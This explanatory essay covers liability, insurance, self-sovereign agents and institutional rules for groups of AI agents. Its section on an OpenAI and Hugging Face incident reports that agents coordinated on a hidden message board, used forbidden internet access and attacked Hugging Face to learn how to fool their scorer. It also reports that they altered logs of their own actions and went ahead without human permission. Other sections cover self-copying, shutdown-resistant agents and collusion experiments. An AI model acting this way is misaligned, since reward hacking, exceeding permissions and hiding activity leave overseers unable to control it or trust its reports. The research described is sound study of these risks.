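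*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that imposing a penalty after the event does not establish what would have stopped the agent from taking a harmful shortcut. It accepts that liability gives organisations a reason to install preventive controls, but an organisation with little to lose may have almost no such reason.

### When the deployer cannot pay

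Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. But the company can lose only the $1 million it has, so its expected liability is $10,000 a year. It could buy a precaution that removes the risk for $60,000 a year. This would save society $40,000 a year on average, but it would cost the company $50,000 more than it saves. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because it doesn't have enough money to pay the damages a court could order.

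Strict liability does not solve this problem, because a larger award against the same company still collects only $1 million. Compulsory insurance can. If *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* the harm, *A* the company's assets and *I* its insurance cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the company's expected yearly cost without the precaution is

*p* × min(*L*, *A* + *I*)

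The company will buy the precaution when the risk of harm, multiplied by its combined assets and insurance cover, exceeds $60,000. At a 1% risk, the assets and cover must total more than $6 million. The company has $1 million in assets, so the law must require more than $5 million of cover.

| Insurance rule | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
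| None | $10,000 | $60,000 | Takes the risk |
| $4 million of cover, priced to the risk | $50,000 | $60,000 | Takes the risk |
| $10 million of cover, priced to the risk | $100,000 | $60,000 | Buys the precaution |
| $10 million of cover, with the same $100,000 premium for everyone | $100,000 | $160,000 | Takes the risk |

The last row is an example of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. The victims receive full compensation, but the company has no financial reason to prevent the accident. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on insurance alone, and proposes tying liability to evidence such as whether the deployer verified the limits on its agent. An insurer therefore needs access to the agent's records both before and after an accident.

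The risk is hard to price because an event with a 1% yearly chance may not happen for decades, and by then the company will have replaced the agent many times. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what agents do, where they work and how much their customers could lose. Insurers already sell cover for AI liability, but that doesn't show that they price it accurately. If the true chance of a $10 million loss were 0.5% rather than 1%, the expected harm would be $50,000, and a $60,000 precaution would waste money.

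Agents also tend to share models, so their accidents may happen together. If 1,000 such companies had independent accidents, insurers would face about ten claims a year, worth $100 million, which the premiums would cover. If one fault in a shared model caused every accident, most years would bring no claims, but a bad year could bring $10 billion in claims. Some proposals would have the government pay losses above a limit, which would keep insurance available but leave taxpayers with the largest risks.

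*The Agent Economy* (2026), which favours blockchain systems, proposes making an agent's human sponsor liable at first, then gradually moving towards insurance and collateral that agents post in cryptocurrency. Collateral is easier to collect than a court judgment. But if the company funds the collateral from its own $1 million, the total available to victims stays the same and the precaution is still not worth buying.

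Compulsory insurance would also lead some companies to stop using agents. A company that earned $50,000 a year from this agent would give it up rather than pay for either the precaution or the full premium. That is the right result here, because the agent earns less than it would cost to make it safe. It would be the wrong result if insurers charged $100,000 only because they did not understand the risk.

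### Agents that obey the law, and agents with rights

Compensation comes too late for some kinds of harm. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users demand them. A landlord who wants to reject tenants because of their race currently has to do it himself or rely on an employee, who might refuse or report him. An agent that always obeyed him would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties on agents without giving them the rights of legal persons, and people would remain responsible for the agents they use.

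A law-following agent has to interpret the law, which is often uncertain and differs between countries. It may refuse a lawful request that resembles a crime, or help an oppressive government enforce an unjust law. Somebody could also retrain a downloaded model to ignore the law. The idea seems most useful for clear prohibitions and for agents that governments and large companies run. It would not have helped Priya, since paying too much for a washing machine is legal.

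Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that sufficiently capable future AI systems with goals of their own should have basic rights to make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm. If people can switch off or alter such a system whenever they like, it has little to gain from cooperating and may have a reason to attack first. If it can trade and keep what it earns, both sides gain more from dealing peacefully, and the system also has property it could lose for breaking an agreement.

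The argument works only for a system that cares about its future wealth and expects people to respect its rights. Even then, a system strong enough to take everything might not need to trade. A more immediate problem is that full legal personhood could become a liability shield, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A company with $50 million could give an agent $100,000, let it take the risks and tell victims to sue the agent. Current law offers little support for the proposal, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood.

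### When an agent has no one behind it

Liability and insurance both assume that somebody runs the agent. Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources to keep itself running, and acts online without a person's continued involvement. Such an agent would need four properties:

- *Operational independence* means that it can work without live human supervision.
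- *Resource autonomy* means that it can earn and spend enough to operate without a sponsor.
- *Persistence* means that it can continue on other computers, so no single company can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability* means that it can change its methods when prices, rules or markets change.

They describe four levels on the way there. At Level 1, a sponsor pays for the agent and can turn it off. A Level 2 agent pays its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account. A Level 3 agent can survive the loss of a host, and a Level 4 agent can also adapt. An agent can reach Level 2 only if its expected income covers its model, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts.

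In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, has some of the properties of one. So do the agents in Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. They sell digital tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically tokens whose value comes from internet jokes. Another agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but that figure doesn't show whether it made a profit.

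The obstacles they list include errors that build up over long jobs and the risk that an agent will damage itself when it changes its own methods. Some of their evidence is old, such as a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. But an agent that can copy itself still needs an income, and neither paper documents an agent that has reliably supported itself for a long time.

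An agent could lose its owner for ordinary reasons. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine one that keeps trading after its owner dies. Their fictional technical standard, dated 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for weaknesses in the rule and concluded that an agent could satisfy it with an owner who existed only on paper. A real registry could reduce this problem by requiring owners to appear regularly and show that they can still stop their agents.

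Even without an owner, an agent depends on businesses that a court can reach.

| Whom the law can reach | What they can do | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | Close the account the agent uses | The agent runs a downloaded model |
| The hosting company | Remove the agent and keep evidence | The host is abroad and ignores the order |
| Payment services and issuers of digital currency | Freeze its money or refuse to deal with it | No company controls the currency it uses |
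| Marketplaces and customers | Refuse to trade with agents that have no verified owner | Some buyers care only about the price |
| The person who launched it | Pay compensation | That person is dead, anonymous or bankrupt |

These businesses can make the agent fail without finding every copy of it. Suppose it earns $50 a day and spends $40. If large marketplaces refuse to deal with it and its income falls to $30, it loses $10 a day, so savings of $1,000 would last 100 days. But bankruptcy may not be permanent. Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can revive the agent by sending money to its wallet.

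Qu and colleagues argue that control by companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely, and that even a few could do serious damage. They are probably right, so making the agents rarer would help much more against small frauds and spam than against a single agent able to disrupt a power grid.

Qu and colleagues also suggest a limited kind of legal personality that would let a court fine the agent or seize its funds. People who launched it or profited from it would remain liable. Maritime courts similarly seize ships whose owners are abroad, without giving the ships rights. Victims of an agent with no money would need another source of compensation. British motor insurers fund payments to people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, and deployers could pay into a similar fund for agents. The drawback is that careful deployers would pay for harm that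 others caused.

### What identification costs

Connecting every agent to a named person would add to the privacy risk that detailed records already create. A whistleblower who used an agent to send evidence to a journalist, for example, could lose the anonymity that protected them. Chan and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary hold the names and release them only when someone has a good reason, such as a legal claim. Number plates work in a similar way, since anyone can see them but only some people can trace them to a driver. Alternatively, a credential might prove that a real person is responsible without revealing who. Either arrangement needs strong security, because a leaked register would help criminals find valuable agents to attack.

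Registration and certification fees, like the cost of other early rules, would burden small developers most. Otsuka and colleagues also see a risk that proposals from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, would create a two-tier web. Governments could reduce that risk by preventing large platforms from accepting only their own identifiers.

A certificate can also mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Certificates for agents could mislead people in the same way if the certifier earns money from every approval and loses nothing when it is wrong.

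People who intend harm may use someone else's identity or refuse to register. Identifiers will therefore be more useful for holding ordinary companies responsible for their mistakes than for catching determined criminals. Identifiers can still make fraud harder if banks and shops refuse large transactions from unidentified agents. Such a rule need not cover everything an agent does online. Priya's agent could compare washing machines anonymously and identify itself only when it was ready to pay.

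## What rules do large groups of interacting agents need?

Liability works best when one agent does something wrong and a court can find whoever runs it, but some harm has no single culprit. Suppose three online shops each use an agent to set the price of the same kettle. Whenever one agent cuts its price, the other two match it within seconds, so the cut wins no customers. All three learn to stay at £40, although the shops would still make a normal profit at £30. Every customer pays £10 too much, even though no agent has lied, disobeyed its owner or sent another agent a message.

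### Why well-behaved agents can make a bad group

Human shopkeepers can fall into the same pattern, but groups of AI agents have some weaknesses that groups of people mostly lack. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032), but five copies of a model with the same blind spot may all miss it 20% of the time. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agreement among many agents may therefore be weak evidence that they are right.

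Agents can also escape a bad reputation. A plumber who cheats people in a small town soon runs out of customers, but an operator can rename an agent or replace it with a copy in seconds. Suppose cheating a buyer earns £200 and a good name is worth £500 in future sales. Cheating loses the operator £300 overall if buyers can recognise the agent. But if buyers trust newcomers just as much, the operator can replace the name for perhaps £1 and profit from cheating every time.

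Speed makes both problems worse. Trading programs have already amplified one another's actions faster than people could respond, even though they could only pass on prices and orders. Agents that use language can also pass on plans, discoveries and bad arguments.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company ran tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work independently. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

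| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage; the later repair happens to erase the board |
| 8 July | An agent sets up a new board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
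| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although a team had seen activity on it in May. The company believes its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring with hindsight.

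The direct damage was fairly limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, quarantined the model that had led the attack and delayed some of its training.

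The agents attacked because they shared a mistaken belief about how they would be scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the findings of the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a published description of the test and expected the automatic scorer to reject such answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

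The agents also treated one another as replaceable. One passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, and others deliberately ended their runs to gather information for the group. Switching off an agent is a weak penalty when others will continue its work.

Some agents objected to the attack and left. Another wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Only a person could give it permission to continue, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

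The incident suggests that interacting in a group can make agents' existing faults much more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that interaction alone makes well-behaved agents go wrong, because these agents already had faults. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards and found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. In a later test, using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The outside investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate.

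### Seven principles from human institutions

Törnberg cites the incident as a reason to study the rules between agents as carefully as the agents themselves. His proposals draw heavily on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She studied how communities share things that anyone could overuse, such as pastures and fisheries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count a farmer's cows, and anyone who cheated had to go on living in the village. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had rules about who belonged, who kept watch, how to punish offenders and how to settle disputes.

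Agents lack much of what made Törbel's rule work. An operator can add a thousand of them overnight, and none has to live with its neighbours. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the person or organisation behind each agent accountable, which requires the same identifiers and records as liability does.

Törnberg also draws on social epistemology, the study of how groups acquire knowledge. A group can cooperate very well on a wrong idea, as the agents in July did. Formal models he cites suggest that more communication can sometimes make a group settle on an answer too early. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that criticism helps only if the group responds to it.

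From these sources he derives seven principles, which he illustrates with scientific research carried out by agents.

| Principle | What it means | Example in a scientific journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Those who benefit must contribute | Agents have to review papers before they can publish |
| Accountable authority | Decisions follow known rules and others can challenge them | Editors keep their role only if they do it well, and authors can appeal |
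| Separate functions | Different judgements stay apart | One process checks whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Independent views | The group avoids copying its own errors | Reviewers come from different operators and models, and write before seeing one another's reviews |
| Criticism and correction | Mistakes can be found and fixed later | The journal rewards agents that repeat studies or find errors |
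| Human direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks | People set research priorities and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | People test the rules and change them | The journal compares two reviewing systems and keeps the better one |

If agents submit 10,000 papers and each needs three reviews, the journal needs 30,000 reviews. Volunteers who write 3,000 would cover only a tenth of the papers. Under Törnberg's reviewing rule, operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of papers. But agents could write quick, worthless reviews, or two operators could praise each other's work. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, although one check on each would double the tasks per paper from three to six.

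He runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for research agents that applies the first five principles. He reports no results from it and presents all seven principles as ideas to test. It is still unknown whether credits lead to careful reviewing, or whether rules that work separately also work together. For example, promoting editors for good performance could reward those who agree with the existing editors, which would weaken the independence that another principle protects.

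### A border around agent markets

Another approach limits how far trouble among agents can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describes markets in which agents trade mainly with one another. In the paper, a market's *permeability* is the strength of its links to the human economy.

Suppose two people's agents are both trying to book the same holiday flat. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The agent that gave way can later spend this currency on something its owner wants more. People would oversee the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money, so a crash in the agent market would not immediately drain bank accounts. Anyone who had bought the currency with ordinary money could still lose that money.

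Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget, so that rich users could not outbid everyone else. Equal budgets would not guarantee equal results, because more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals. People without an agent would need some other protection.

An agent market completely sealed off from the human economy would be useless, since agents eventually have to buy things that people make. No single company controls how closely agents and people trade, so even a partly sealed market is hard to create. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without coordination, an agent economy highly permeable to the human one will emerge by accident.

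### Separation of powers

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that in existing systems the same agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan would divide these powers as a constitution divides them between a parliament, a government and courts. One body would set the rules and limits for a job, another would do the job, and a third would check the result before anyone released it or took an irreversible step. Participants would put down a deposit and lose some of it if they broke the rules.

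A hospital's purchasing agent, for example, could not raise its own spending limit or approve its own order. But three bodies that run copies of the same model could all overlook the same mistake, so they also need the independence that Törnberg recommends. Ruan's version also relies on a blockchain and a digital token from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. Its main example, an international financial settlement, is a design exercise rather than a trial.

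### Could these designs stop the kettle agents?

Competition law generally targets agreements to fix prices, and the kettle agents never made one. A border around their market would not help either, because their customers are people outside it. A border would help more if the agents sold computing time to other agents, because overcharging would then mainly raise prices inside the market, and controls on currency exchange could slow the effects outside.

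Separation of powers could work only if the checking body looked at patterns. If it examined one price at a time, it would approve £40 for a kettle, because that price is legal. It would have to notice that three shops had kept the same high price for weeks while their costs fell, and then impose a penalty large enough to matter.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for that penalty:

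*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

Here Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding for one round, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is what the penalty costs the firm. If collusion earns a shop an extra £2,000 a week and the chance of a penalty is 20%, the penalty must cost at least £10,000, so a deposit of £5,000 would be too small.

Törnberg's principles suggest using different models and keeping records that an independent body can examine. Using different models may not be enough to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of AI-run firms sell two products, and compared three pairs in which both firms used the same model with three in which they used different ones. The mixed pairs colluded about as much as the matching ones.

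The firms chose how much to produce, and prices depended on the total. They could collude by dividing the market, with each taking over one product. The researchers ran the same six pairs under three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each set. The first had no rule against collusion, the second added a written ban to the firms' instructions, and the third used software to detect signs of collusion and impose warnings, fines and temporary suspensions from a published list.

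| Result | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | $79,800 | $76,700 | $66,800 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and one model colluded more under it. Enforcement worked much better, although firms still tried to collude. They received 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty.

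Customers might gain less than the result suggests. The researchers scored collusion with the same two measures that the software checked, market concentration and specialisation, so firms could have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines while keeping prices high in some other way. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall. The design separates powers much as Ruan proposes, since one program detects violations and another can apply only penalties that the published rules allow.

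### More experiments with the same agents under different rules

Penalties worked less well in a simulated town. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports four studies, with 79 runs in total, that used only Grok models because these had been the most violent in an earlier version of the town. The agents could talk, vote, steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings.

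Software that refused every crime before it took effect blocked all 341 attempts across 18 runs. When crimes were instead allowed but victims could report them, a signed record of every action proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when victims had to rely on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. Signing the actions without enforcing any rules had no effect.

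Yet punishment did not stop the worst offender. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, the same agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. Offenders also began to target the agents that had reported them.

The two experiments may differ because their agents had different goals. The firms were told to maximise profit, and fines reduced it. The town's main offender had a prompt that encouraged trouble, so the penalties may not have taken away anything it was pursuing. Blocking actions in advance avoids this problem but works only when software can recognise the forbidden act. A punch is easy to define, but whether a £40 price for a kettle is suspicious depends on context. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a system they had designed themselves, though they registered their plans in advance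 and published their data.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested ordinary trading rules instead of punishments. Four AI buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, from three trades that gain 70, 45 and 5. The study kept these numbers fixed and changed only how the agents traded, across four model families and 1,000 trading periods.

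| How agents trade | Share of the possible gain achieved | Average trades (three is best) |
|---|---|---|
| All send secret offers and a central rule matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Agents take turns to accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | 1.91 |

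Which model did best also depended on the rules. Gemini achieved 100% of the possible gain with central matching but only 35% when agents took turns, while Claude did better taking turns. A marketplace that tests its rules with one model could therefore get much worse results when customers use another.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, using eight models and 40 runs per condition. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round, and the fish left in the lake doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A lake that holds 100 units can supply 50 every round, more than the 35 that five agents need, but one that holds 56 can supply only 28, enough for four agents.

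In the larger lake, groups that could pass laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm adjusted for the number of comparisons. The power to pass laws helped little in the lake that eventually shrank to 56 units, where groups did not have enough to share. Groups with that power avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs there, and groups without it never did. Adding a reserve of 100 units raised the rate for groups that could pass laws to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared the reserve instead of expelling someone.

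Nearly all the direct evidence comes from 2026. Ruan cites a simulated economy from 2025 in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, and attributes this to a lack of enforcement. That figure alone cannot show that enforcement would have prevented the deception.

### Do these results apply to deployed agents?

The exact percentages probably would not hold in other settings. In a separate test by Rehm, one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A company could therefore change its agents' behaviour by rewriting their instructions, even under the same market rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found large differences between runs with identical rules, so a single successful trial would be weak evidence that the rules work.

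A more serious difference is that agents in the simulated town could not attack the system that enforced its rules, while the agents at OpenAI could. Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents altered some logs of their own actions and practised making one command look like another, although the investigators did not see them change the original records. Real agents also have owners with money at stake, who may look for loopholes themselves.

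The failure of written bans is more likely to carry over to deployed agents. In July, some of OpenAI's agents wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was probably outside their task and continued anyway. The experiments also give good reason to expect market rules to affect deployed agents, though nobody can yet predict by how much. A marketplace could measure the effect by randomly assigning real agents to different rules, with low spending limits and a person ready to stop the trial.

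### Who should set the rules?

Platforms will probably write many of the early rules because they run the places where agents meet, but a dishonest platform can abuse that power. In the last study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents belonged to three organisations, one of which could also run the system that judged crimes. An honest host prevented all crime, while a dishonest one let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tactics led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. The victims' agents never tried to expel the cheats, although the rules allowed it, so owners cannot rely on their agents to notice a corrupt platform.

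A platform can also favour one side without cheating, through its choice of who posts prices. In Chupilkin's experiment, buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but 14% when buyers did. The side that posted prices tended to make generous offers to attract a trade. A marketplace that earns its fees from sellers therefore has a reason to prefer that buyers post prices.

Governments can represent people who never use an agent, such as the kettle buyers, and can fine a platform's owner. But governments are slower and may protect their own country's companies. Standards bodies can make different platforms' records compatible, but they usually cannot punish anyone, and companies that sell the products needed to meet the standards often help write them.

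Users have the most direct interest in fair rules but the least time to study them. Letting their agents vote on their behalf would be a poor substitute, because whoever designs the ballot could decide the result. Rehm showed agents two forms of the same law to expel a member. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim.

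Törnberg argues that people should keep authority over the goals of agent groups and the risks they may take, and that those in charge should answer to the people affected. If shops' agents all kept the price of a kettle at £40, for example, a parliament could decide when such parallel pricing becomes unlawful and set the penalty. The marketplace would supply the records, and a regulator with no stake in its profits would judge the case. The shops should not all see those records immediately, because a live list of every rival's prices would make it easier for their agents to keep the price at £40.
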